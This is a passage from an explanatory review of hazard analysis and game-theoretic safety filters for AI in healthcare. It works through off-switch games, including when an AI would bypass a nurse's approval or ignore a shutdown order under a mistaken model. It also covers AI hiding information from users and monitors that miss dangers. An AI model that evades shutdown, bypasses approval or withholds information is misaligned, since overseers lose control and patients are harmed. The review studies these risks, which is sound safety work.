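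*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed application to physical care. The researchers' prototype robot has two arms that hold a patient with weak upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray, because radiation prevents staff from doing so. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and lawyers took part in the wider hazard analysis, though the paper does not give their number. The researchers first used SHARD, an older type of method in which analysts ask whether each step could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. They then used STPA to analyse the radiographer's and patient's actions.

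The team used STPA to identify 35 unsafe actions, 19 of which it rated as high hazards, and seven common user errors. For example, a rushed radiographer might trigger the X-ray before the patient is still, exposing the patient to radiation for a useless image. The team's remedy was to lock the X-ray until the patient is stable and has agreed, the arms have stopped and the radiographer has confirmed. Patients can also act unsafely, such as by moving away before the robot has returned to its rest position.

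The two analyses led the team to refine all 19 of its original requirements and add eight. SHARD alone accounted for 13 of these 27 changes, STPA alone for seven and both together for seven. The comparison isn't fair, because the team deliberately left the technical faults to SHARD, but it suggests that a hospital should keep its older methods when it adopts STPA.

Stefanakos and colleagues know that their results miss some harms, such as deep distress and loss of dignity, because their only category for non-physical harm was "annoyance". Any other gaps are unknown because they worked from a model of the examination and no clinic has used the robot.

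### Analysts, probabilities and completeness

STPA's results depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They reply that the method makes these judgements visible so that others can check them. It does, but a hospital still needs to know whether a second team would find a potentially fatal hazard that the first missed. Even the same analyst may get different results the second time. One test of STPA and two related methods found only weak to moderate reliability and validity.

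Using several analysts probably helps. Dallat and Salmon found in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* that individuals did poorly with Net-HARMS, another systems method, but that their pooled results were much more valid. Some of the apparent false alarms turned out to be credible risks.

A second criticism is that STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas reply that software and people don't fail at random in the way that fault trees require. This claim is too strong for people, since the hospital can plant errors and measure how often the nurse misses them. Without such figures, the hospital can't rank the long list of scenarios that STPA produces. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank theirs because they lacked the data. STPA is probably most useful for deciding what to measure, such as how often the AI bases a proposed dose on an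 old kidney result.

The hardest problem is knowing whether the analysis has missed anything. An analyst can check that she has considered each of the four types of unsafe action for every action in the control structure. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists finding gaps among the aims of its scenario method. But these checks cover only what is in the control structure. The control structure for the dose case has no pharmacist, so nobody using it would ask what happens if the pharmacy sends a stronger solution of the drug.

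Two teams that search separately can compare their lists to estimate how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all hazards, there are 30/0.6 = 50 in total. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four remain. This estimate is likely too low, because a hazard that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

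### When AI helps with the search

An AI can fill in an STPA table in minutes, and *The Competence Shadow* asks what this does to the engineer who reviews it. Its main concern is the hazards she no longer looks for once she has seen the AI's list. It describes four effects and gives each an illustrative value:

| Effect | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| The AI's list shapes what she counts as a hazard | She can still think of 80% of hazards |
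| She spends most of her effort checking the list | 30% of her effort is left for her own search |
| She doubts hazards that the AI didn't list | She keeps 70% of them |
| Managers shorten the schedule because the AI is fast | She has 60% of the usual time |

Multiplied together, these leave her with about 10% of her normal ability to find what the AI missed. Call this fraction *s*, and let *h* and *a* be the shares of hazards that she and the AI would each find alone. Together they find

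*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*.

If she would find 85% alone and the AI 65%, the result is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or 68%, much less than she would find without the AI. The paper also calculates results for three other ways of working: 84% if the AI only does paperwork, 88% if people and the AI work separately and combine their lists, and 90% if a person finishes her own list before the AI looks for gaps.

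The paper says that its percentages are illustrative, and none of them was measured. Multiplying them is also an assumption. It implies, for example, that an engineer with 30% of her effort left finds 30% as many hazards, although she would probably find more in the first hour of a search than in the last.

The calculations have problems too. The paper states that reviewing the AI's list does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of hazards, but its formula gives 84%. The 88% for separate work assumes three people instead of one. With one person, the same formula gives 84%. This is less than she finds alone, which is impossible if the combined list includes everything she found. The 90% for working first assumes she has all her usual time. If managers cut that time by the same 40%, she finds 51% by herself and the AI raises this to about 67%, no better than reviewing the AI's list.

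Most of the evidence behind the model comes from other tasks. The paper cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work outside the AI's abilities. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people who saw the AI's candidate answers were only 56% as accurate as people working unaided when the AI was wrong. If the first three values in the model are set to 56% and the engineer keeps all her time, she and the AI find 82% of hazards, only slightly fewer than she finds alone. This is only a rough check, because judging an answer differs from searching for hazards, but it suggests the effect could be real but much smaller than in the paper's example.

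The paper also assumes that the AI finds 65% of hazards. It cites a 2024 study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote, but current models are far more capable. If an AI found 90% of hazards, using its list would be the better choice even under the paper's pessimistic values.

Carlucci and colleagues had a language model write their 250 scenarios before they verified them, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the AI tool itself, treating the language model, its automatic checks and the engineer as controllers. This analysis covers the tool's own failures, but AI models carried out part of it and may have missed the same things as the tool.

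*The Competence Shadow* calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each way of working. Until then, a hospital could ask its staff to list the hazards before they open the AI's list, and give them as much time as they had without the AI.

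## Can human–AI interaction be written as a game?

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what several parties do, and the parties may be partners as well as rivals. It offers a way to calculate whether the AI could still prevent harm once an STPA scenario has begun, which a hospital can't work out from a list of scenarios.

A game over time has players, here the nurse and the AI, and a state that their actions change. For example, an approved dose raises the drug level in the patient's blood, which affects what either of them can safely do an hour later. Neither player can observe the whole state. A policy specifies a player's action for everything the player might have observed so far. Analysts assign each outcome a payoff, like the utilities in Horvitz's rule, and look for the policies that do best.

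Researchers have described human–AI interaction as two kinds of game. In an assistance game, the person and the AI want the same outcome, but only the person knows what it is. In a safety game, the AI has to avoid harm even if the person does the worst thing the analyst considers possible.

### Learning what the person wants

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the assistance game, in which a person and an AI receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state, on both players' actions and on a number θ (theta) that describes the person's preferences. The person knows θ, but the AI starts with probabilities for θ's possible values and updates them by watching what the person does.

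In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.53, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.06. The robot infers that she likes paperclips and makes 90, worth 47.7. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, but the robot infers that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore loses 0.06 on her own items and gains 2.3 on the robot's.

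The nurse's best policy is therefore to teach the AI, although nobody programmed teaching as a goal. This is a problem for an AI that learns by assuming people do what is best for the task at hand. If the nurse exaggerates a dose correction to get her point across, such an AI will learn the exaggerated dose.

Games where both players have private information are generally very hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the assistance game is easier, because the person's only private information is θ. The analyst can treat the pair as a single decision-maker with an unknown θ, and the AI needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for θ. The calculation can still be enormous. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackled an assistance game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in a setting similar to the building game Minecraft.

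### Why an unsure AI might accept an off switch

An AI that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. In the game, the AI can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it.

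In the dose case, suppose a good dose is worth 1 and a harmful one is worth −10. The AI correctly estimates that 2% of the doses it proposes are harmful, but it can't tell which ones. Acting without permission is worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78 per dose on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the nurse never makes a mistake, asking her is worth 0.98, because she blocks exactly the harmful doses. An AI that chooses the option with the best average result for her will therefore ask.

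Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives. Asking is strictly better whenever the AI gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if it is 99% confident of one. The result matters for an AI that can bypass the approval step, as Amazon's Kiro agent could.

Real nurses make mistakes. Suppose that she catches 90% of harmful doses and wrongly rejects a fraction *r* of good ones. Asking her is better than acting alone only if

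0.02 × 10 × 0.9 > 0.98 × *r*,

which means that *r* must be below about 18%. A competent nurse easily meets this. But if the AI puts the share of harmful proposals at one in 10,000, the limit falls to about 0.09%, and the AI does better by its own calculation to bypass any nurse who rejects more than about one good dose in 1,100. An AI that is completely certain will defer only to a person who never errs. Sometimes that is right. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

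Designers can't fix overconfidence simply by making the AI more uncertain. In the researchers' simulations, an AI that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to wait for the person's decision but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. The researchers also acknowledge a limitation of their model, which assumes that the AI can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it could learn this another way, it might disable the off switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself.

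### When the AI's model is wrong

An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, and the theorem assumes that they haven't. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the AI's description of human preferences has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. A coin toss determines whether a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the person. With the sign error, the AI calculates that the action is worth at least 2 whichever way the coin fell, so no instruction can change its decision. In the 5% of cases where the AI has the error and the action is harmful, it ignores her order to shut down and she loses 50. Since she can gain at most 2 in the other cases, her average result is at best 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

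If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order, the person can get an average of 0.9. The problem returns if the AI can take a route on which the button doesn't work. Carey argues for shutdown mechanisms that rely on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. This seems right for a hospital, which can check a physical stop button on a pump much more easily than an AI's probabilities for everything a nurse might want.

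A wrong model of the person can also make the AI less helpful. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports simulations in which a person and a robot prepare a recipe that only the person knows. They always succeeded when the simulated person deliberately taught and the robot expected it. When the person acted somewhat randomly and as if alone, the same robot succeeded only 36% of the time. Even a robot with the right model of that person succeeded only 48% of the time, so most of the loss came from the lack of teaching rather than the wrong model.

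Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that the AI may misunderstand the answer. In his example, an assistant wants to book a hotel and thinks its value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if the assistant always understands the answer. If it confuses yes and no with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so the assistant should stop asking once it misunderstands more than about 1.2% of answers. An AI might also decline to ask if it gives extra weight to the worst outcome, because an answer can be misleading. Neth also notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximizing an expected payoff. The theorem therefore shows what would follow from such a design and can't be used to predict how a given chatbot will react to a stop command.

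### When the two players know different things

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, an AI has code that deletes files for a user. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows which type of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

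| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an AI with exactly the user's goals, working for a user who never makes mistakes, should act without asking her half the time.

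If the AI could tell her which code it has, she would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved that whenever the AI can pass on everything it observed, the person can safely make every decision. In some games, however, giving the person more information or allowing only limited communication makes the AI defer to her less often. This suggests that a screen with room for only part of the AI's reasons could leave a nurse with less authority than its designers expect, even if it improves the average result.

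An AI that shares the person's goals may also have reasons to hide information from her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, identified three:

- It knows something that she doesn't and has no other way to tell her. For example, it removes incompatible versions from a list of software so that she picks one that works.
- It wants to learn her preferences, so it changes the options she sees and watches what she chooses.
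- She makes fewer costly errors with less information.

Good communication in both directions removes the first two reasons, but the third can remain even when neither player has private information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. A full manual gives her the exact values, while a summary only identifies the better setting, which is worth 4 on average. If her chance of choosing correctly increases with the difference in value between the settings, in the way that Emmons and colleagues assume, she averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. By the same logic, an AI might withhold detailed lab results from a nurse to help her decide. The hospital might still want her to have them, because a nurse who sees only the AI's summary can't catch an error in it.

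### A game against the worst case

In an assistance game, the AI maximizes average reward, so it may accept a small chance of disaster in return for better results the rest of the time. Bajcsy and Fisac separate people's values, which the AI should pursue as far as possible, from their needs, which set limits it must never violate. They define safety as continuing to meet a person's critical needs. In one of their examples, a chatbot helps a child prepare food. Telling the child to fetch a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave, so a safe answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

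Their formalism has these parts, here with a hospital example:

| Part | Meaning | Dose example |
|---|---|---|
| World state, *s* | The situation outside the two players | The drug level in the patient's blood |
| AI's internal state, *z*ᴬᴵ | The AI's picture of the interaction so far | Its estimate of the level |
| Human's internal state, *z*ᴴ | The person's beliefs and intentions | She thinks the patient needs more pain relief |
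| Allowed human actions | Everything the analysis treats as possible for a person in a given internal state | She adds up to 2 units an hour |
| Real failure set | World and human states that violate a critical need | The level is above 10 |
| Inferred failure set | AI states in which, by the AI's estimate, there may be a failure | The estimate is above 10 |

The analyst chooses the allowed human actions. They can include everything a person could physically do, or exclude some behaviour, such as knowingly doing harm. These choices are operational assumptions in the sense used earlier.

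The safe set contains every AI state from which the AI has a policy that avoids the inferred failure set forever. The policy must work for every world state and human state that the AI can't rule out, and for every sequence of allowed human actions. To calculate the safe set, the analyst defines a margin, ℓ, which measures how far the system is from failure and is negative once it has failed. The value of a state is

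*V*(*z*ᴬᴵ) = max over AI policies of [min over human policies of (min over time of ℓ)].

Read from the inside out, the expression takes the closest approach to failure over the whole future, minimises that distance over everything the rules allow the person to do, and then maximises it over the AI's policies. The value is the best margin that the AI can guarantee. If it is negative, the AI can't rule out a failure. The calculation assumes worst-case behaviour without claiming that real people, such as nurses, try to harm patients.

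An AI that followed this policy all the time would be safe but of little use, since it would care only about avoiding failure. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore use the game to build a safety filter, which leaves the AI alone until the last moment at which it can still prevent harm. The filter has three components:

1. a fallback policy, which aims only to avoid failure;
2. a monitor, which checks whether the fallback would still work after the action that the AI proposes;
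3. an intervention rule, which lets the action through if it passes the check and otherwise replaces it, for example with the fallback.

Their theorem states that if the fallback can keep the system safe from the starting state, the filtered system never enters the inferred failure set, whatever the AI proposes and whatever allowed action the person takes. At each step, the filter either accepts a proposed action that leaves the system in a state where the fallback still works, or uses the fallback, which also leaves it in such a state, so the same argument applies at the next step.

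The theorem holds for any fallback policy, but a weak one makes the filter intervene more often. Solving the game gives the best fallback, and therefore the filter that intervenes least. In theory, this framework does all four jobs set out at the beginning.

### A drug level that must not exceed 10

Suppose that the level of a drug in a patient's blood falls by 2 units an hour and must not exceed 10. Each hour, the AI advises a dose of 0, 2 or 4. The nurse gives that dose and may add up to 2 units on her own judgement. The next level is

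level now − 2 + advised dose + nurse's extra dose.

In the worst case, the nurse adds 2 every hour, which exactly replaces what the body clears. The level then rises by whatever the AI advises:

| Level now | Highest level next hour if the AI advises 0, 2 or 4 | Advice the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6, 8 or 10 | 0, 2 or 4 |
| 8 | 8, 10 or 12 | 0 or 2 |
| 10 | 10, 12 or 14 | 0 |

The AI can always stop the level from rising by advising 0, so every level up to 10 is safe. At level 8, the value is 2, because the level starts 2 units below the limit and the AI can keep it there. The filter must block advice of 4 at that level, because the nurse could then raise the level to 12. If the software's fallback could lower the advice only to 2, the level could rise by 2 every hour and no starting level would be safe.

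If the nurse may add up to 4 units, the level can rise by 2 an hour even if the AI always advises 0. A patient who starts with no drug in the blood could reach 4 after one hour and 12 after five. No level is safe, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. A filter that checked only one hour ahead would miss this, because a patient at level 2 can't exceed 4 in the next hour.

The two cases differ only in the assumption about the nurse. A more detailed assumption can restore the guarantee. If she may add up to 4 units, only while the screen shows a level below 6, advice of 0 keeps the level below 8 for any patient who starts below 6 and lets it fall for the others. Every level up to 10 is then safe again, provided the screen is accurate and she reads it. The hospital could also program the pump to refuse more than 2 extra units an hour, so the guarantee would depend on the pump rather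 than her restraint.

The example so far ignores the danger of giving too little. Suppose the level must also stay at 4 or above. If the nurse adds no more than 2 units and never gives less than the AI advises, every level from 4 to 10 is safe. But if she may also skip doses, no level is safe, because the level could fall by 2 an hour and the AI can only advise. The analyst therefore has to limit the nurse's omissions as well as her actions.

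### Where the guarantee stops

The filter prevents the failures that the AI infers, which may differ from the real ones. If the AI estimates a level of 7 from an old blood test and the true level is 9, the filter allows advice of 2. The nurse adds 2, the estimate rises to 9, and the patient reaches 11. Bajcsy and Fisac defined safety from the AI's perspective because an AI can act only on what it can detect. If the analyst knows that the estimate could be wrong by up to 2, the filter can treat 7 as 9 and allow only advice of 0. This margin would not protect against a larger error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, likewise lists up-to-date estimates with justified error bounds among a filter's practical requirements, along with corrective actions that the machine can carry out.

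The theorem also requires an accurate monitor. For the drug level, the monitor is a line of arithmetic. For a conversation, Bajcsy and Fisac propose that an AI learn the monitor by playing the safety game many times against a simulated adversary. A learned monitor that wrongly passes one dangerous action in 1,000 doesn't satisfy the theorem, though it may still be useful. A monitor that approved everything would also approve the starting state, so a monitor's approval of that state is no evidence that the theorem applies.

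A less obvious problem is that the equation for learning the value step by step relates the current state's value to the values of the states that could follow, averaged over what the AI might observe next. Suppose that after a certain dose there is a 90% chance of a state with value 3 and a 10% chance of one with value −1, from which the AI can't guarantee safety. The average is 2.6, so the dose appears safe, even though one patient in ten ends up in a state from which harm may be unavoidable. Such an equation can't by itself guarantee safety on every path. Using the lowest value instead of the average would fix this, but would make the filter more cautious. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Bajcsy and Fisac co-wrote, keeps the average but drops the worst-case assumption about the person, treating people's responses as part of how the world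 changes.

Over-caution is already a problem in the original version. If a nurse could conceivably add 4 units, the filter finds no safe level, and a hospital that insisted on a guarantee would never give the drug. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that rigid worst-case assumptions have often caused this problem in control engineering. They propose "appropriate pessimism", which means using AI models trained on human behaviour to predict what people might plausibly do in a given context, and guarding against the worst of that. Others are working on the same problem. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes research in which a robot adjusts its assumptions as its certainty about the person changes, and *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) addresses over-caution in the automatic control of an anaesthetic.

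A narrower assumption makes the system more useful, but people will violate it more often. Suppose nurses add more than 2 units in one hour out of 10,000. With 100 patients on the drug around the clock, that happens about every four days. Most of these patients would be well below the limit and come to no harm, but the hospital would have to estimate how many are not, and would then have a risk estimate instead of a guarantee.

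Psychological harm is harder to handle. Bajcsy and Fisac include it in the real failure set, together with injury, financial ruin and social exclusion, but they give no way to measure how close a person is to it. A drug level of 9 is 1 unit from the limit, but nobody knows how many discouraging answers separate a sad user from a harmed one, and the number surely varies between people. Distress may also be appropriate, as when a patient learns of a serious diagnosis. The AI may also fail to detect the harm, as in Bajcsy and Fisac's example of a chatbot that makes a subtly racist remark without detecting its effect on the user.

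Bajcsy and Fisac suggest three sources for the failure set: explicit rules that society agrees on, the common sense that language models have learned from text, and feedback from individual users about needs such as a severe allergy. An allergy suits this approach because the user can state it in advance, but many psychological limits become clear only after someone has crossed them. The evidence they offer for common sense is only a few examples in which GPT-4 recognized hazards. Newer models would probably recognize many more, but an obvious hazard such as metal in a microwave is much easier to recognize than loneliness that develops over months of conversation.

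Bajcsy and Fisac also expect the assurances to improve as AI does, because better models will predict people more accurately. This is plausible for the monitor and the allowed human actions, but better prediction doesn't settle what should count as failure. It could also help an AI to manipulate people, a risk they acknowledge. They are cautiously optimistic because a filter needs only the range of plausible responses, not which one is most likely, and such a range is harder to exploit.

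The statistical assurances expected for now would not rule out rare events with severe consequences. Testing the filter on thousands of simulated patients could give the hospital an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit would hold only for nurses who behave like the simulated nurses in the tests.

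## Has the game approach worked on language models?

The game approach has worked in part, and so far only in simulation. Pandya and colleagues built a safety filter for AI agents that read and write text, and tested it on driving, shopping and advising a driver. In the last test, the driver was another language model, so the result is informative only to the extent that the model behaves like a human driver.

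### Turning the game into a training problem

In the drug-level example, simple arithmetic was enough to find the value of a state, meaning the best safety margin the AI can guarantee. An agent that reads web pages can be in far too many states for that. Pandya and colleagues had dropped the worst-case opponent, so they could instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and gradually improves its estimates of where each one leads.

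The equation for the value also needed a change. It sets the value to the smaller of two numbers, the margin at the next step and the best value available after that. Suppose a patient's drug level stays at 8, which is 2 below the limit. The value *V* should be 2, but the equation becomes *V* = min(2, *V*), and −5 satisfies it just as well. A program that starts from a wrong estimate may never correct it. Pandya and colleagues therefore used a discounted version from earlier research:

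*V* = (1 − *γ*) × margin + *γ* × min(margin, best value afterwards).

With their *γ* of 0.99, the patient's equation is *V* = 0.02 + 0.99 × min(2, *V*), and only *V* = 2 satisfies it.

A drawback of discounting is that distant harm counts for less. Suppose the margin stays at 2 until an unavoidable failure, when it drops to −1. If the failure is more than 40 steps away, the discounted value is positive, which counts as "safe". This hardly matters on a driving track of about 20 steps, but it could hide harm that builds up over months of conversation.

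The filter was a single small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Such a model normally scores every possible next word or word fragment by how well it continues the text. Pandya and colleagues retrained it so that the scores estimated safety. Suppose the scores are −0.3 for "steer right", −0.1 for "straight" and 0.4 for "left". If the driving agent proposes going straight, the filter blocks the action because its score is negative, and replaces it with "left", which has the highest score. The same scores therefore serve as both monitor and fallback. For whole sentences, the team blended the safety scores with the original model's scores, because a model trained only for safety tends to produce gibberish.

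### Driving and shopping

In the driving test, the model read a description of the car's position, its heading, two obstacles and the edges of the road, then chose a direction every half second. Steering by itself, it reached the end of the track in 77.3% of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8%. A version that received the true state as numbers succeeded in 85.2% of runs, so working from text lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points.

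GPT-5, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, scored only 39.5%. This is weak evidence of what such models can do now, because the comparison models date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones have overtaken them. The models tested also had to reply with a single letter, and GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting.

A more durable finding is that a monitor must raise the alarm while its fallback can still act. The team trained a second monitor to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and paired it with a fallback that steered well when it had control throughout. The pair barely improved on the unprotected agents because the monitor raised the alarm too late to turn. A drug filter that checks only one hour ahead has the same weakness. The jointly trained filter achieved the highest success rate with all three driving agents, although the team trained it only once.

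The filter rarely blocked an action unnecessarily, with an error rate of 1%, but it blocked only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback then failed to recover. The theorem behind safety filters therefore doesn't apply, and Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. They suggest that statistical methods could add one after training.

In the shopping test, an agent could remove up to five items from a cart to bring it under $50. The test used only eight starting carts. The filter succeeded on seven (87.5%), the same as GPT-4o, while the same small model succeeded on five (62.5%) before training.

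### Advice that has to work through a person

The third test is closest to the nurse's situation, because the AI could only give advice. The model Llama-3.1-8B played the driver, who decided what to do with the advice. The ordinary driver had no special instructions about advice. A second version followed advice only if it sounded very urgent, and otherwise chose a different direction from the one recommended.

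| Simulated driver | Success without advice | Advice only when the monitor saw danger | Advice at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 84.9% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 53.3% |

The bottom row matters most for interaction. Pandya and colleagues gave the adviser the safe direction in its prompt, along with the fact that this driver would follow only urgent advice. Even so, when the adviser gave advice at every step, the success rate was more than 30 points lower than with the ordinary driver. Having the correct answer is not enough if the adviser can't get the person to act on it, and a test of the adviser alone would miss this difference.

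Because the model was given the answer, the test also measured its persuasion rather than its judgement. Training helped little with the ordinary driver, since the untrained model already reached 82.4% success when it gave advice at every step. With the driver who needed urgency to be persuaded, training raised success from 42.9% to 53.3%.

The weak monitor probably explains the gap between the last two columns. The correct answer was available in both cases, but in the middle column the driver proceeded alone whenever the monitor detected no danger.

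Real people would differ from both drivers. The filter intervened at 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the other. The simulated driver's instructions never changed, however many warnings it received, whereas a nurse whose screen marked seven in ten proposals as urgent would soon stop believing the warnings. But she would probably ignore a mild warning rather than change her action because of it. The filter also needed the driver's intended action before the car moved. This is easy to get from a language model and feasible to get when a nurse enters a dose, but harder with someone at a steering wheel.

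Training required a simulator that showed whether each run ended in harm, and nobody has a reliable one for most uses of AI. *SafePred* (2026) instead uses a language model to predict the immediate and delayed risks of actions by agents that use computers. But *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that such predictions can be unreliable, and that agents may not act properly even on correct ones.

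Pandya and colleagues' filter also enforces one fixed definition of failure, so a new budget rule or a patient's allergy would require retraining. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports progress on this problem for robots, using a single filter that can enforce different constraints, each given as a sentence. The filter reduced collisions, but they remained frequent in two tasks when it had to find the obstacles in camera images.

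### Filtering a model from the inside

The same mathematics can also be applied within a single answer. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) treated the numbers a language model computes as it writes as the state, and offensive text as the failure. They trained a small network to predict from those numbers whether the text would turn offensive. If the predicted safety margin fell too low, a filter adjusted the numbers slightly to steer the model towards a safer continuation.

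On one model, Llama2-7b, the monitor caught 98% of offensive completions but wrongly flagged 25% of harmless ones. Across five open models, it gave an average of 7 to 10 tokens' warning (a token is a word or part of one). This is useful, but false alarms would outnumber correct ones if offensive text were rare. If 20 answers in 1,000 were offensive, the monitor would flag nearly all of them, along with about 245 harmless ones.

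Steering worked on 54% to 85% of the prompts that had led to offensive text, depending on the model. Karnik and Bansal used the same automatic classifier to define offensiveness in training and to judge the results, so offensive text that the classifier missed counted as a success. Some steered answers also made no sense, such as a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that they covered only offensive language, so their monitor would not catch politely worded advice to take an overdose.

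*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a generative model as four nested processes, which run across the tokens of a text, the layers of the model, the steps of producing an answer and the exchanges with the outside world. Each process has its own state and could have its own controller. Karnik and Bansal's filter acts on the third process, and Pandya and colleagues' on the fourth. In the fourth, the paper treats the user's reply simply as the world's response to the model's last action. An engineer can use this structure to decide where to place a controller, but a safety claim about the exchange still depends on what the user might reply.

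### Do language models behave like the people they imitate?

Bajcsy and Fisac hoped to get that range of replies from AI models trained on human behaviour. Recent comparisons with real users are discouraging, at least for general-purpose models simply told to act as a user.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users who brought the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users, who gave more information at the start and complained less. As a simulated user, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike.

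An accurate average can also hide large errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks on which an agent had succeeded half the time overall with simulated users. With American participants it succeeded at a similar rate, 45%. But on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 31% of the time with people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. Some of this is chance, because the simulated rates came from only five runs per task. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, so a filter tuned on simulated users might protect some groups less well than others.

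In the nurse example, the most worrying difference between real and simulated users is how they respond to the assistant's mistakes. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compared the user's next message with a simulated one. When the assistant endorsed a wrong belief, real users objected 12% of the time and a simulator based on a GPT-6 model objected 58% of the time. When it wrongly challenged a belief, the figures were 24% and 49%. Other language models judged who was right, and Huang had not planned this comparison in advance. Still, the simulated user behaved more like a fact-checker than a person with an opinion. A hospital that tested its AI on simulated nurses of this kind would probably overestimate how many harmful doses its real nurses would question.

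Simulators may also vary too little. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of AI agents and groups of people chose repeatedly between two roads, where travel was fastest if the group split evenly. Each group received a tip naming the emptier road and a warning that others might take it too. About 96% of the GPT agents took the other road, so the average journey lasted 95 minutes instead of the ideal 60. Groups of people who got the same message stayed close to an even split. Agents based on Claude and Gemini shifted in the same direction, but less completely.

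Such uniformity could make a filter unsafe. In the drug-level example, suppose that simulated nurses never add more than 1 unit an hour, though real ones sometimes add 2. At level 7, a filter based on the simulation would allow advice of 4, since 7 − 2 + 4 + 1 = 10, but a real nurse could add 2 and take the patient to 11.

Training simulators on real conversations helps, but a simulator can sound like a person without behaving like one. *TRACER* (2026) presented a specially trained simulator that judges could not tell from a person, whereas they spotted general models over 98% of the time. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced another, UserLM-8B, whose opening messages were about as varied in wording as real ones. Yet it scored 62 out of 100 on Zhou and colleagues' index of resemblance to people, compared with 71 for GPT-4o and 93 for one group of people measured against another. *UXBench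 Pro* (2026) found that showing models examples of real dialogue made most of them sound more like users but seldom made them react more like users.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical assistants against different simulated users, then had 283 people compare them. People preferred the assistant trained against a role-playing model to the untrained one only 51% of the time, although its scores with its simulated partner had risen. They preferred the assistant trained against a simulator fitted to real conversations 58% of the time. The study measured preference, not safety, but a filter trained against a role-playing driver could well have the same problem.

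### A guarantee tested with people

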